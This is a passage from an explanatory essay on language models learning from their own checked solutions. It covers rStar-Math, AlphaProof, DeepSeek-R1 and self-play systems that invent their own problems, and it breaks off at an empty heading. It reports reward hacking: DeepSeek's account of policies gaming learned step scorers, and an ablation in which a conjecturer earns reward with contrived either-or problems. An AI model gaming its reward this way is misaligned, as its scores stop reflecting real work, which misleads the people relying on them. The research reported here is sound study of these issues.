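A little outside help can also get learning started. Cai and colleagues gave models 20 worked examples from a teacher in each of three rounds, chosen from problems at or just beyond the edge of what each model could solve, and followed them with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning varied widely, with one model's pass@256 rising from 12.2 to 36.7 percent on the 2025 AIME and another's falling from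 73.6 to 55.4 percent on a broader mathematics test. The method with worked examples widens the range of problems a model can solve, but it depends on a teacher, so it doesn't show that a model can widen that range alone.

The Lean experiment shows a large gain, but only with a few attempts per problem. Wang and colleagues first trained two models on examples of specifications, many of them supplied by stronger models. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on test cases and learned judges. The two stages together raised the larger model's pass@4 from 14.3 to 84.3 percent, and reinforcement learning improved both models beyond what the first stage achieved alone. Four attempts are too few to show whether reinforcement learning enabled the models to solve new problems or only made rare correct answers more likely.

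What a model learned before reinforcement learning also affects the result. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from a model trained only to predict text. When the model had already studied correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made answers it could already produce more likely. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model that had seen problems with two linked parts could learn to solve problems with three to five. A model that knew the separate skills but had never seen them combined did not improve.

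Even a real gain may come from a small change in behaviour. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 percent after reinforcement learning. Sampling that favoured the original model's likeliest answers did not reproduce the gain. Letting the original model write the solutions, but using the trained model's choice at the roughly 4 percent of positions where their first choices differed, recovered 90.5 percent of it. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent. With 256 attempts, the original model with the trained model's substitutions solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone. Training with the verifier apparently taught the model which few decisions mattered, which could not be determined from the original model's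 probabilities.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In its experiments, training changed which answers a model gave, but not how the model internally represented arithmetic errors. The finding covers only one kind of representation, so it doesn't rule out deeper changes elsewhere.

Yue and colleagues seem to have described a common result of ordinary training, not a fixed limit. There is weaker evidence that models learn completely new strategies. In *OMEGA* (2025), models improved at the kinds of problem they practised, but their scores stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different approach, and *RL Grokking Recipe* reports similar failures. Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and far less training than the leading companies can do, so they don't settle what larger systems can learn.

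### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the decline in quality that can occur when each model trains on the unselected output of the previous one. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated this for several generations. Rare material disappeared first, errors built up, and later models wrote repetitive nonsense. Quality declined much less when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

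Rare material disappears because a sample can miss it by chance. If one text in 100 mentions a fact, a sample of 100 texts has a 37 percent chance of leaving it out. The next model is then trained without the fact and can't pass it on. Including real data in each generation's training set gives every model another chance to learn it.

Keeping all the earlier data also stops errors from building up, at least in a simple case. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n new samples, and each batch adds a random error with variance σ²/n. If each generation uses only the previous one's output, the errors accumulate, and after ten generations the variance is 10σ²/n. If each generation averages everything produced so far, including the original data, the tenth batch has a weight of only one tenth. The total variance is then

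(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) ≈ 1.55σ²/n

and it never exceeds about 1.64σ²/n, however many generations follow.

A verifier also improves the training data. If a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and trains on all its answers, 40 percent of its examples are wrong. A sound verifier removes the wrong ones, so the next model learns from better answers than the last one gave on average.

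In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, Gwern argues that results on model collapse don't apply to real language models, because developers never discard all real data and train only on random outputs. This is a good answer to the fear that machine-written text must ruin later models, but training can still narrow the range of answers a model produces. A verifier that rejects wrong answers can't restore a rare correct one that the model has stopped producing. The falls in pass@256 all happened in training that used verifiers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that such losses make a model less useful for search, because search depends on varied answers. A loop that searches with each new model can therefore raise the model's average score while reducing the variety of answers available to the next search.

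## Language models trained on their own checked solutions

A language model can learn from its own solutions to problems, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games, but text lacks several of the conditions that made this method work so well in Go.

### What changes from Go to text

A Go player never has more than 362 options, so a game of 200 moves can go in at most about 10⁵¹² ways. If a language model chooses among 100,000 fragments of text at each step, it can write a 500-fragment solution in 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways. Nearly all of those texts are nonsense, but no search could try more than a tiny share of the sensible ones. Search programs for text therefore usually treat a whole line of reasoning as one move and consider only a few that the policy proposes.

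Text is simpler than Go in one respect, because each move only adds a line to the text so far, and a program can always compute the result exactly. But the rules of Go exclude illegal moves, whereas nothing stops a model from writing a false step such as 7 × 8 = 54 and continuing from it.

Solving a mathematics problem involves no opponent either, so a fixed set of problems gets easier as the model improves, until the model learns almost nothing from practising on it.

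Finally, something has to check the finished solution. A proof checker tests every step, but a comparison with a known answer tests only the last line, and bad reasoning can end in a right answer. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 36/64 into 3/4. A program that checks only final answers would accept the first solution, and training on it would teach the model the faulty method.

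### The simplest loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published an early version of the loop in *STaR* (2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". It has three steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a set with known answers.
2. A program keeps the solutions that reach the right answer and discards the rest.
3. The model trains on the solutions that remain, and the cycle starts again.

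Training a language model on its own checked solutions is a form of expert iteration. An answer key replaces the rules of Go, and sampling replaces tree search.

Like any method that trains on selected answers, the loop can use only problems that the model sometimes solves, so the training set fills up with problems the model already handles fairly well. STaR partly gets around this by giving the model the right answer to a problem it has failed and having it write reasoning that leads to that answer. But this reasoning can be contrived, and checking the final answer doesn't reveal that.

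### How a step gets its score

Checking a solution against an answer key shows whether the final answer is right, but not which step is wrong. In 2024, several research groups used tree search to score individual steps. The tree starts from the problem, and each branch adds a step, so many solutions share their first few steps. If most of the solutions that include a given step end in the right answer, that step was probably a good one.

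Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, describe a system from Microsoft Research Asia that does this in the plainest way. Each finished solution counts as +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. A step's score is the average over all the solutions that pass through it:

Q(step) = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong)

If a step appears in eight solutions and six of them are right, its score is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. If another step appears in four solutions and only one is right, its score is (1 − 3) / 4 = −0.5. The scores depend only on which solutions are right, so nobody has to mark the steps by hand.

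These scores depend on the model that finishes the solutions, so a good first step gets a low score if the model can't finish the solution from there. They are also unreliable when few solutions pass through a step. If the model succeeds half the time after a certain step, and the search tries only four solutions from there, all four will succeed one time in 16 and the step will look perfect.

Systems differ in how they use the scores. AlphaMath (2024) trains a value function to reproduce the averages, so the next search can judge a step before finishing the solution. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that AlphaMath improves the policy and the scoring model together over several rounds, without human intervention. ReST-MCTS* (2024) estimates how likely a step is to help reach the right answer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei,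 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the value function in ReST-MCTS* takes the entire partial solution as input, so the function can account for a mistake several lines earlier.

Guan and colleagues consider the averages too noisy for a value function to copy. A search can usually tell a good step from a bad one, but it can't reliably rank three good steps. Their *process preference model* therefore learns only from comparisons. At each point in a solution, the system picks the two highest-scoring steps that led to right answers and the two lowest-scoring steps that led to wrong ones. Each pairing of a good step with a bad one adds an error of

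−log σ(r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the scores that the model gives the good and the bad step, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training raises the good step's score relative to the bad step's, and it doesn't need an exact target score for either. The error is 0.69 when the scores are equal. Scores range from −1 to 1, so the good step can lead by at most 2, which gives an error of about 0.13.

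The comparisons helped a little. The finished system solved 89.4 percent of the problems in MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, when this model guided the search, and 88.2 percent when a model trained directly on the averages guided it. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the difference was one problem.

### Four rounds of rStar-Math

rStar-Math practised on 747,000 problems with known answers. The model writes each step twice, once in words and once as Python code, and the system discards any step whose code doesn't run. This removes some nonsense, but code can run perfectly and still compute the wrong thing. From the correct solutions to each problem, the system picks the two with the highest average step scores, and the policy trains on those.

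The four rounds differed in which models ran the search and how hard they searched:

1. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion weights, wrote the solutions, with eight attempts per problem. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on them. The first preference model was unreliable because eight attempts gave poor scores.
2. The small model now wrote its own solutions, usually 16 per problem. These gave better scores and the first reliable preference model.
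3. The preference model began to guide the search.
4. The system made 64 and then, if necessary, 128 more attempts at problems that it had not yet solved.

The table shows how many of the training problems the search solved in each round, followed by the resulting models' test results. "Alone" means the policy wrote a single solution, and "with search" means the preference model guided a search and chose the final answer.

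| Round | Training problems solved | MATH, alone | MATH, with search | AIME 2024, alone | AIME 2024, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 58.8% | – | 0% | – |
| 1 | 60.2% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

When the finished system searched through 64 solutions per problem, it reached 90.0 percent on MATH and 53.3 percent on AIME. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 85.5 and 44.6 percent.

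Most of the improvement with search came from the learned scores. Guan and colleagues also paired the first round's policy with each of the four preference models. Changing only the preference model raised the result on MATH from 75.2 to 87.0 percent, and replacing the first round's policy with the final one added only another 2.4 points.

The search also produced better training examples than plain sampling. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.4 percent on MATH after training on solutions picked by the search, and 72.4 percent after training on randomly chosen correct solutions from the third-round policy. After training on open collections of solutions by GPT-4, a far larger model, it scored 69.6 percent at best.

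The first round of training distilled a larger model's solutions into the small model, although Guan and colleagues write that their system works "without distillation from superior models". Those solutions account for 10.8 of the 19.6 points that the small model gained on MATH without search. They account for much less of its gain on AIME, where it improved mainly by training on its own solutions. By the end, the small model beat the larger one on five of seven tests when each wrote a single solution, so it had done more than copy the larger model.

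Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B went through all four rounds, because the researchers had few graphics processors. They trained three other small models on its fourth-round solutions and paired them with its preference model. These models also improved greatly, one of them from 41.4 to 86.4 percent on MATH, but they did not learn from their own solutions. One run of four rounds is weak evidence that the loop would work as well from a different starting point.

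The rising share of solved training problems also overstates the progress, because the system searched harder in later rounds. The researchers stopped after the fourth round because the remaining problems were not worth solving. Of the 20 they checked, 19 had wrong answers in the answer key. GPT-4 had written many of the unsolved problems as additions to the set. The system had accepted such a problem if at least three of GPT-4's ten solutions agreed.

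### AlphaProof's practice in Lean

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system much closer to AlphaZero. It works in Lean, a formal proof language with the exact rules that ordinary text lacks.

A proof in Lean starts from a goal, the statement to prove. The user applies *tactics*, short commands that change what is left to prove. One tactic might split the goal "A and B" into two goals, and another might prove a goal by arithmetic. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't work, and the proof is complete when no goals are left. The remaining goals are like a position in Go, and a tactic is like a move.

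AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. It reads the current goals, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so a goal that needs 11 more has a value of −11. The search turns this into a score:

Q = 0.99^(tactics left − 1)

The score is 1 with one tactic left, about 0.90 with 11 left and about 0.37 with 101 left, so it steers the search toward short proofs.

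Proofs also require changes to the search. When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so their combined value is that of the hardest one. The search tends to work on that goal first. If AlphaProof can't prove it, little effort has been wasted on the easier ones.

There are also far too many possible tactics to list, so AlphaProof draws six from its policy at each new state. With the settings that Hubert and colleagues report, it draws six more after about 2,150 visits to that state and another six after about 6,800. If several tactics lead to the same state, the program keeps only one.

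AlphaGo Zero searches, plays a move, and searches again. AlphaProof has no opponent waiting for a move, so it never has to commit to a tactic. It keeps one search tree for the entire proof and stops when it finds a complete proof or disproof, or reaches its simulation limit.

### Eighty million statements

People have written millions of mathematics problems in ordinary language but have translated very few into Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, as a translator. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. Gemini expanded these into about 7,000 examples with written explanations, and a loop much like STaR's increased the number to about 70,000. In that loop, the translator translated problems that already had a correct Lean version. AlphaProof tried to prove that each new version was equivalent to the correct one, and the translations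 it proved equivalent became training examples.

The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. On 50 Olympiad problems, it produced a correct translation 60 percent of the time. Errors like these do little harm in practice problems, though they would be serious in a software specification. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that is worth trying to prove or disprove, and AlphaProof attempts to disprove statements half of the time.

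A program called the matchmaker keeps AlphaProof's practice at a suitable level, as an equal opponent does in Go. It favours statements that AlphaProof has not tried much or solves only some of the time. A statement that AlphaProof keeps failing to settle gets a tenth of the usual weight, and one that it proves every time gets a thousandth. The matchmaker also allows a longer search after each recent failure, starting at 250 simulations and rising to at most 16,000.

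AlphaProof's network learns only from finished proofs and disproofs, not from failed searches. For each state in a proof or disproof, the policy learns to predict the next tactic, and the value function learns to predict how many tactics were left. AlphaGo Zero's network, by contrast, learns from the search at every position of every game.

The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems, which served as starting points for the training, took more, about 100,000 TPU-days. Go needs no compute for this step because the rules set the starting position.

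By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30 percent of past Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions of the network could not solve that many even with far more search. This is good evidence that training moved what the search had found into the network, as it did in Go and Hex.

### Training for a single problem

When an ordinary search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train further on that problem. Gemini writes variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalisations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems. It then writes variants of the most promising ones, repeating this up to 15 times to produce hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on the variants and the original problem, using the same loop as before, and stops when it has proved the original. Lean checks every proof, so the variants don't need known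 solutions.

Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for university students. The computing in the table is the average per problem:

| Method | Computing | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
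| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added about 11 percentage points. Training on variants, with 1,000 times as much computing as that longer search, added about 15 more. The plain search was tested with at most 12 TPU-hours, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the last gain came from the variants rather than the extra computing. With the most computing, AlphaProof solved more than 70 percent of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only 20 percent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

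In July 2024, DeepMind tried an earlier version of AlphaProof on that year's Olympiad. It stopped the main training before the problems came out, and experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. For each problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions such that...", Gemini suggested 500 answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them in ten-minute searches. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers to one problem and 98 percent for another, but only 7 percent for the hardest.

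AlphaProof then proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, after two to three days of training on variants of each. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. One of the three it proved was the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants had solved. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Two mathematicians marked the proofs by the official rules and gave the combined system 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

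Days of training for one proof would be a poor way to win a competition, but the training also makes the network better at that kind of problem without any new human solutions. However, a person still chose the problem, and the variants stay close to it. Hubert and colleagues also point out that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of mathematical ideas, while research adds new ones. They describe giving an AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting as an open problem.

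### Why DeepSeek sampled whole solutions

In January 2025, the same month as rStar-Math, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained without a search tree or scores for individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a model that had only learned to predict text. It wrote a group of complete solutions to each problem. Fixed rules checked whether each solution had the right final answer and the required format, but nothing judged the reasoning in between. Training then made solutions more likely if they scored above the group's average, which takes the place of a value function.

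The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its solutions became much longer. It began to check its own steps, go back, and try other approaches, although it had not been taught to do so by example. Like o1, it now did part of its search within a single solution.

The DeepSeek researchers had also tried the alternatives, and they reported what went wrong. Models that score single steps had three problems:

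- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- A learned scoring model leads to *reward hacking*, in which the policy finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the scoring model to prevent this takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

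They still found such models useful for choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search, but the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

Tree search failed for related reasons. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, so the researchers limited how many the search could try at each point, and it then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a value function at every step, and they found it very hard to train one that was accurate enough. AlphaGo's value function and policy had improved together, but here the value function didn't become good enough to sustain that process. Searching with a ready-made value function did improve a finished model's answers, but improving the model itself through repeated rounds of search and training remained a major challenge. The researchers added that their failures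 didn't prove that these methods can't work.

rStar-Math had succeeded with much the same ingredients, but on an easier version of the task. It worked only on mathematics, its steps were blocks of code that a computer could run, and its models were small enough for many attempts per problem.

The final scores don't show which method is better, because the models differ so much in size. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did far better on AIME 2024 than rStar-Math's 53.3 percent, but it had 671 billion weights and rStar-Math's policy had 7 billion. When the DeepSeek researchers applied their method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a slightly older model of the same size as rStar-Math's, it reached 22.3 percent. rStar-Math's policy reached 26.7 percent without search, though its first round of training used a larger model's solutions. At equal size, the two methods look roughly level, and DeepSeek's is much simpler. It also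 scales better, because thousands of chips can generate complete solutions at the same time, while each step of a tree search depends on the results of earlier ones.

### Where tree search still helps

Sampling whole solutions and rewarding the correct ones has since become a standard method in published research on reasoning models. Most of the experiments on whether such training adds new ability used some form of this method. The leading companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so it is unclear whether any of them have gone back to using learned value functions.

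In August 2026, Wei and colleagues still named heavy computation and unreliable scores as the two main obstacles to tree search in language models. They recommend tree search for tasks where a program can check the finished result, such as mathematics and programming. They report typical gains on these tasks of 10 to 40 percent over having the model write one solution without searching. The gains are usually marginal for open-ended writing, and easy problems don't need a search. If a learned score is only loosely related to correctness, a longer search can make the answers worse, because it finds more of the steps that the score overrates.

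Search doesn't have to be elaborate to help. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* mentions work in which best-first search, which extends the most promising partial solution at each step, was competitive with more complex methods when given enough compute.

AlphaProof benefits from features of Lean that arguments in ordinary English lack. Each step is well defined, a program checks it immediately, and the remaining goals specify exactly what is left to prove. A value function also has a clear quantity to predict, the number of tactics needed to finish the proof.

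The argument for recursive self-improvement doesn't depend on tree search, since sampling many attempts is also a kind of search. But the drawback of giving up value functions grows with the length of the task, because a model that learns only from final results has to finish each attempt before it learns anything. This is a small problem for a competition question that takes minutes. If a research project took two weeks, a group of 16 attempts would take 32 weeks of work and produce only 16 final results to learn from. A reliable estimate of whether a half-finished project is going well would be far more useful for such long tasks, but also much harder to learn.

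### What people still supply

None of these systems started from rules alone, as AlphaGo Zero did:

| System | What the model learned from first | Problems | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStar-Math | Pretraining, then a larger model's solutions | 747,000, mostly from public collections | Answer keys |
| AlphaProof | Code and mathematical text, then 300,000 steps from human proofs | About 1 million, translated into 80 million statements | Lean |
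| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretraining | Reasoning problems with known answers | Answer keys and fixed rules |

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of mostly human text, matters most. A network that began with random weights would essentially never write a correct solution, so there would be nothing to train it on. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed no human examples of reasoning during its reinforcement learning, but its starting model had already been trained on many. In early experiments, the DeepSeek researchers found that some smaller starting models hardly improved on AIME, and they recommend starting with a large one.

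AlphaProof also depends on people for the definitions, theorems and tactics its proofs use, which come from Mathlib, a library that volunteers have written for Lean. The DeepMind team added about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics. AlphaProof could not practise subjects the library lacked, so another system had to handle Olympiad geometry. Human proofs also made up a tenth of the examples in every training batch.

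The final version of DeepSeek-R1 used more human input than R1-Zero. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the researchers first trained the new version on thousands of examples in a natural, conversational style. Later stages added training on writing and other general tasks, and on human preferences. These changes made little difference on AIME 2024, where R1 scored 79.8 percent and R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent. The human input mostly improved how the model communicates and how well it follows instructions.

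People provided nearly all of this before the loops began. rStar-Math's later rounds needed no new human solutions, and neither did AlphaProof's million training steps. So the third premise, that the cycle can run many times without new human data, holds in mathematics for at least as long as the problems last. But problems run out, and rStar-Math stopped when it had solved nearly every one whose listed answer was correct. By the end of AlphaProof's main training, only a fraction of its 80 million statements remained undecided.

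## Systems that also invent their own problems

A system that writes its own problems might never run out of them, and since 2025 several research groups have built such systems from language models.

### Why a fixed set of problems runs dry

A model learns little or nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeed or all fail. If it makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability s, it gets a mixture of right and wrong ones with probability

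1 − s⁸ − (1 − s)⁸

That is about 99 percent when s is 0.5, 8 percent when s is 0.99, and 0.8 percent when s is 0.001. Training on a fixed set of problems pushes the success rate towards 1 on the easier ones and leaves it near 0 on the hardest, so the model learns from fewer and fewer problems.

For language models, the nearest equivalent to Go's evenly matched opponent is to divide the work between a *conjecturer*, which invents problems, and a *solver*, which tries to solve them. The conjecturer earns a reward for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use the formula

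r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. If the solver gets two attempts out of eight right, the conjecturer earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Once training has raised the solver to six out of eight, the same problem earns only 0.25, and at eight out of eight it earns nothing. The conjecturer therefore has to write harder problems as the solver improves. Problems that the solver never solves have to earn nothing too, because otherwise the conjecturer could get the highest reward by writing impossible ones.

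This formula measures only difficulty. A pointless problem earns as much as a useful one if the solver fails at both equally often.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

In Absolute Zero, one language model is both conjecturer and solver, and all the problems are about short Python programs. The model writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Because the computer checks answers by running the program, the conjecturer can set a problem that it couldn't solve itself. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different outputs on two runs.

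Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small programming model, in this way. Its average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on three programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on six mathematics tests, although it had practised only on programs. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 problems from human collections, but several models trained on human mathematics problems were better at mathematics.

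Larger models gained more. Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tasks like those used in training, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without a verifier. Their conjecturer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the conjecturer's reward is

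r = 1 − 2·|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when exactly half of the answers agree. In each round the conjecturer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those for which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

A model with 4 billion weights gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests over three rounds, then got worse with further rounds. Models of the other sizes also got worse eventually, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after the first round.

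The way R-Zero labels its questions makes such a decline likely. If the most common answer to a question is wrong, training makes that answer more common, and no outside check corrects it. The conjecturer's reward also favours questions that split the solver's answers, where the most common answer is least reliable. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) adds that once the model has nothing more to learn from the questions, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce what it already does.

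*Survive or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes two possible remedies, a better reward and a stricter gate (a filter that decides which invented tasks the solver trains on). With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward tested, even one based only on agreement among the solver's own answers. None of the rewards kept training stable without the gate. When the solver's reward came from agreement, giving the conjecturer access to the true answers even sped up the collapse, because the conjecturer's tidy tasks made the solver's answers agree sooner without being right.

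*J-Zero* (2026) reports that earlier methods without human-written problems stopped improving within two rounds, whereas a later system that also trained a judge kept improving through ten. The judge began as an existing scoring model, so the system did not start from scratch.

Other systems use outside information. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists systems that write questions from documents or from a few labelled examples. In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) gave a question writer and a solver a search engine, and trained them to ask and answer factual questions. With 3 billion weights, the solver answered 32.6 percent of test questions correctly, compared with 32.7 percent for a similar system trained on human questions. With 7 billion weights, the figures were 37.2 and 38.4 percent.

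"Zero data" in these papers means that people supplied no practice questions. The models were still pretrained on human text, and Dr. Zero's search engine also retrieves human-written documents.

### Two hundred rounds in Lean

Most of these experiments were too short to show whether a system can keep improving by inventing its own problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed a much longer one. They chose a fixed set of hard problems and asked how many a system could eventually solve if it invented easier problems to practise on.

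The problems were statements in Lean, the formal proof language that AlphaProof uses. The Stanford University researchers began with a large public collection of school to undergraduate mathematics that AI systems had translated into Lean. They removed statements that existing provers could easily prove, as well as statements that a prover could disprove. They then drew 5,000 of the remaining statements at random and used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to remove those it classified as unprovable, which left 3,323.

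Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, has three roles, all starting from the same model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B:

- The *solver* writes complete proofs, which Lean checks.
- The *conjecturer* receives a problem that the solver has never solved and writes a related but simpler one.
- The *guide* reads both problems and scores the new one. It is a learned judge, and its weights stay fixed throughout.

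In every round, the solver makes eight attempts at each of the 3,323 problems and at each invented one. It trains only on correct proofs of problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts, so training isn't spent on problems it can already solve most of the time.

The conjecturer's reward is the product of two scores. The first is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero, except that the easiest 30 percent of the batch earn nothing. The second comes from the guide, which rates a problem's relevance to the unsolved one from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and notes whether it has any unnecessary premises:

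guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Suppose the solver proves an invented problem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and a redundancy of 0. The guide score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the guide score and the reward are automatically zero.

Bailey and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on the 3,323 problems alone. They tried three versions of that and used the best. They counted the share of problems that each system had solved at least once, and fitted a curve to it:

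R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of proofs the system has written so far, used as a proxy for computing power. R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the upper limit the curve approaches. When C equals C_mid, the share solved is halfway between R₀ and A. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Self-Guided Self-Play, which invents its own problems, had a ceiling 7 percent higher than reinforcement learning alone, and it passed the latter's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. Reinforcement learning had failed to solve 1,346 of the problems after 4 million attempted proofs. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost a tenth of these within 8 million attempts. The extra attempts somewhat favor Self-Guided Self-Play in this comparison, but it made steady progress on those problems from the beginning.

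After about 200 rounds and 6.3 million attempts, the system had solved more of the problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times larger, did with four attempts per problem. This doesn't make it the better prover in general, because it had tried each problem about 1,600 times while training on the same set, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt had succeeded. Still, the result shows that long practice can make up for a large difference in model size when the target problems are known in advance.

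### How the conjecturer and the solver fail

The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the guide, the conjecturer began earning its reward with useless problems, an example of reward hacking. More than 80 percent of its problems ended up with either-or conclusions, compared with under 10 percent in the original set, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long.

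Such a problem might ask for a proof that, for every whole number n, n² + n is even, or n² + 41 is prime, or n is greater than 2n. The statement is true because the first part always holds, so the solver only has to pick out that part. With enough irrelevant parts added, the solver sometimes fails, which makes the problem look usefully difficult.

The version without the guide gave the solver far more provable practice problems than the full system did, yet the solver solved fewer of the original ones. Its fitted ceiling was 65.5 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for the full system. The gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the fitted curve, since refitting it to random halves of the data moved the ceiling by about 1.1 percent. But the full system was ahead at every point in training, and the contrived problems became common only after about 4 million attempts, so the gap might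 grow in a longer run.

Showing the conjecturer an unsolved problem mattered more. Without an unsolved problem to look at or the guide, it produced many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Even the version that ended up producing either-or statements did much better.

Bailey and colleagues also tried leaving the conjecturer untrained, as AlphaProof does when it uses a fixed model to write variants of a problem. This prevented the either-or statements, but the solver soon learned to solve the kinds of problem the conjecturer wrote and had little left to learn from. This worked better than reinforcement learning alone but worse than training the conjecturer without a guide.

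The other failure began when the researchers replaced the solver's training method with CISPO, which scores each attempt against its group's average, as DeepSeek's method does. The solver's proofs quickly lost their variety. A solver that writes nearly the same proof every time either always succeeds at a problem or always fails, and the conjecturer gets no reward in either case. With no reward to learn from, the conjecturer stopped improving, and the system reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO without invented problems. The loss of variety that lowers pass@k in ordinary training can therefore halt self-play.

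The loop also needed more human help than the term "self-guided" suggests. The researchers ran a long test, read the invented problems, identified their flaws, and wrote instructions for the guide to mark down problems with those flaws. The rule against complicated conclusions therefore came partly from people diagnosing an earlier failure. The guide had also been giving scores in the wrong format almost half of the time, so the researchers trained it on 2,048 sample judgements from GPT-4.1 mini, another OpenAI model.

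### Starting from random networks

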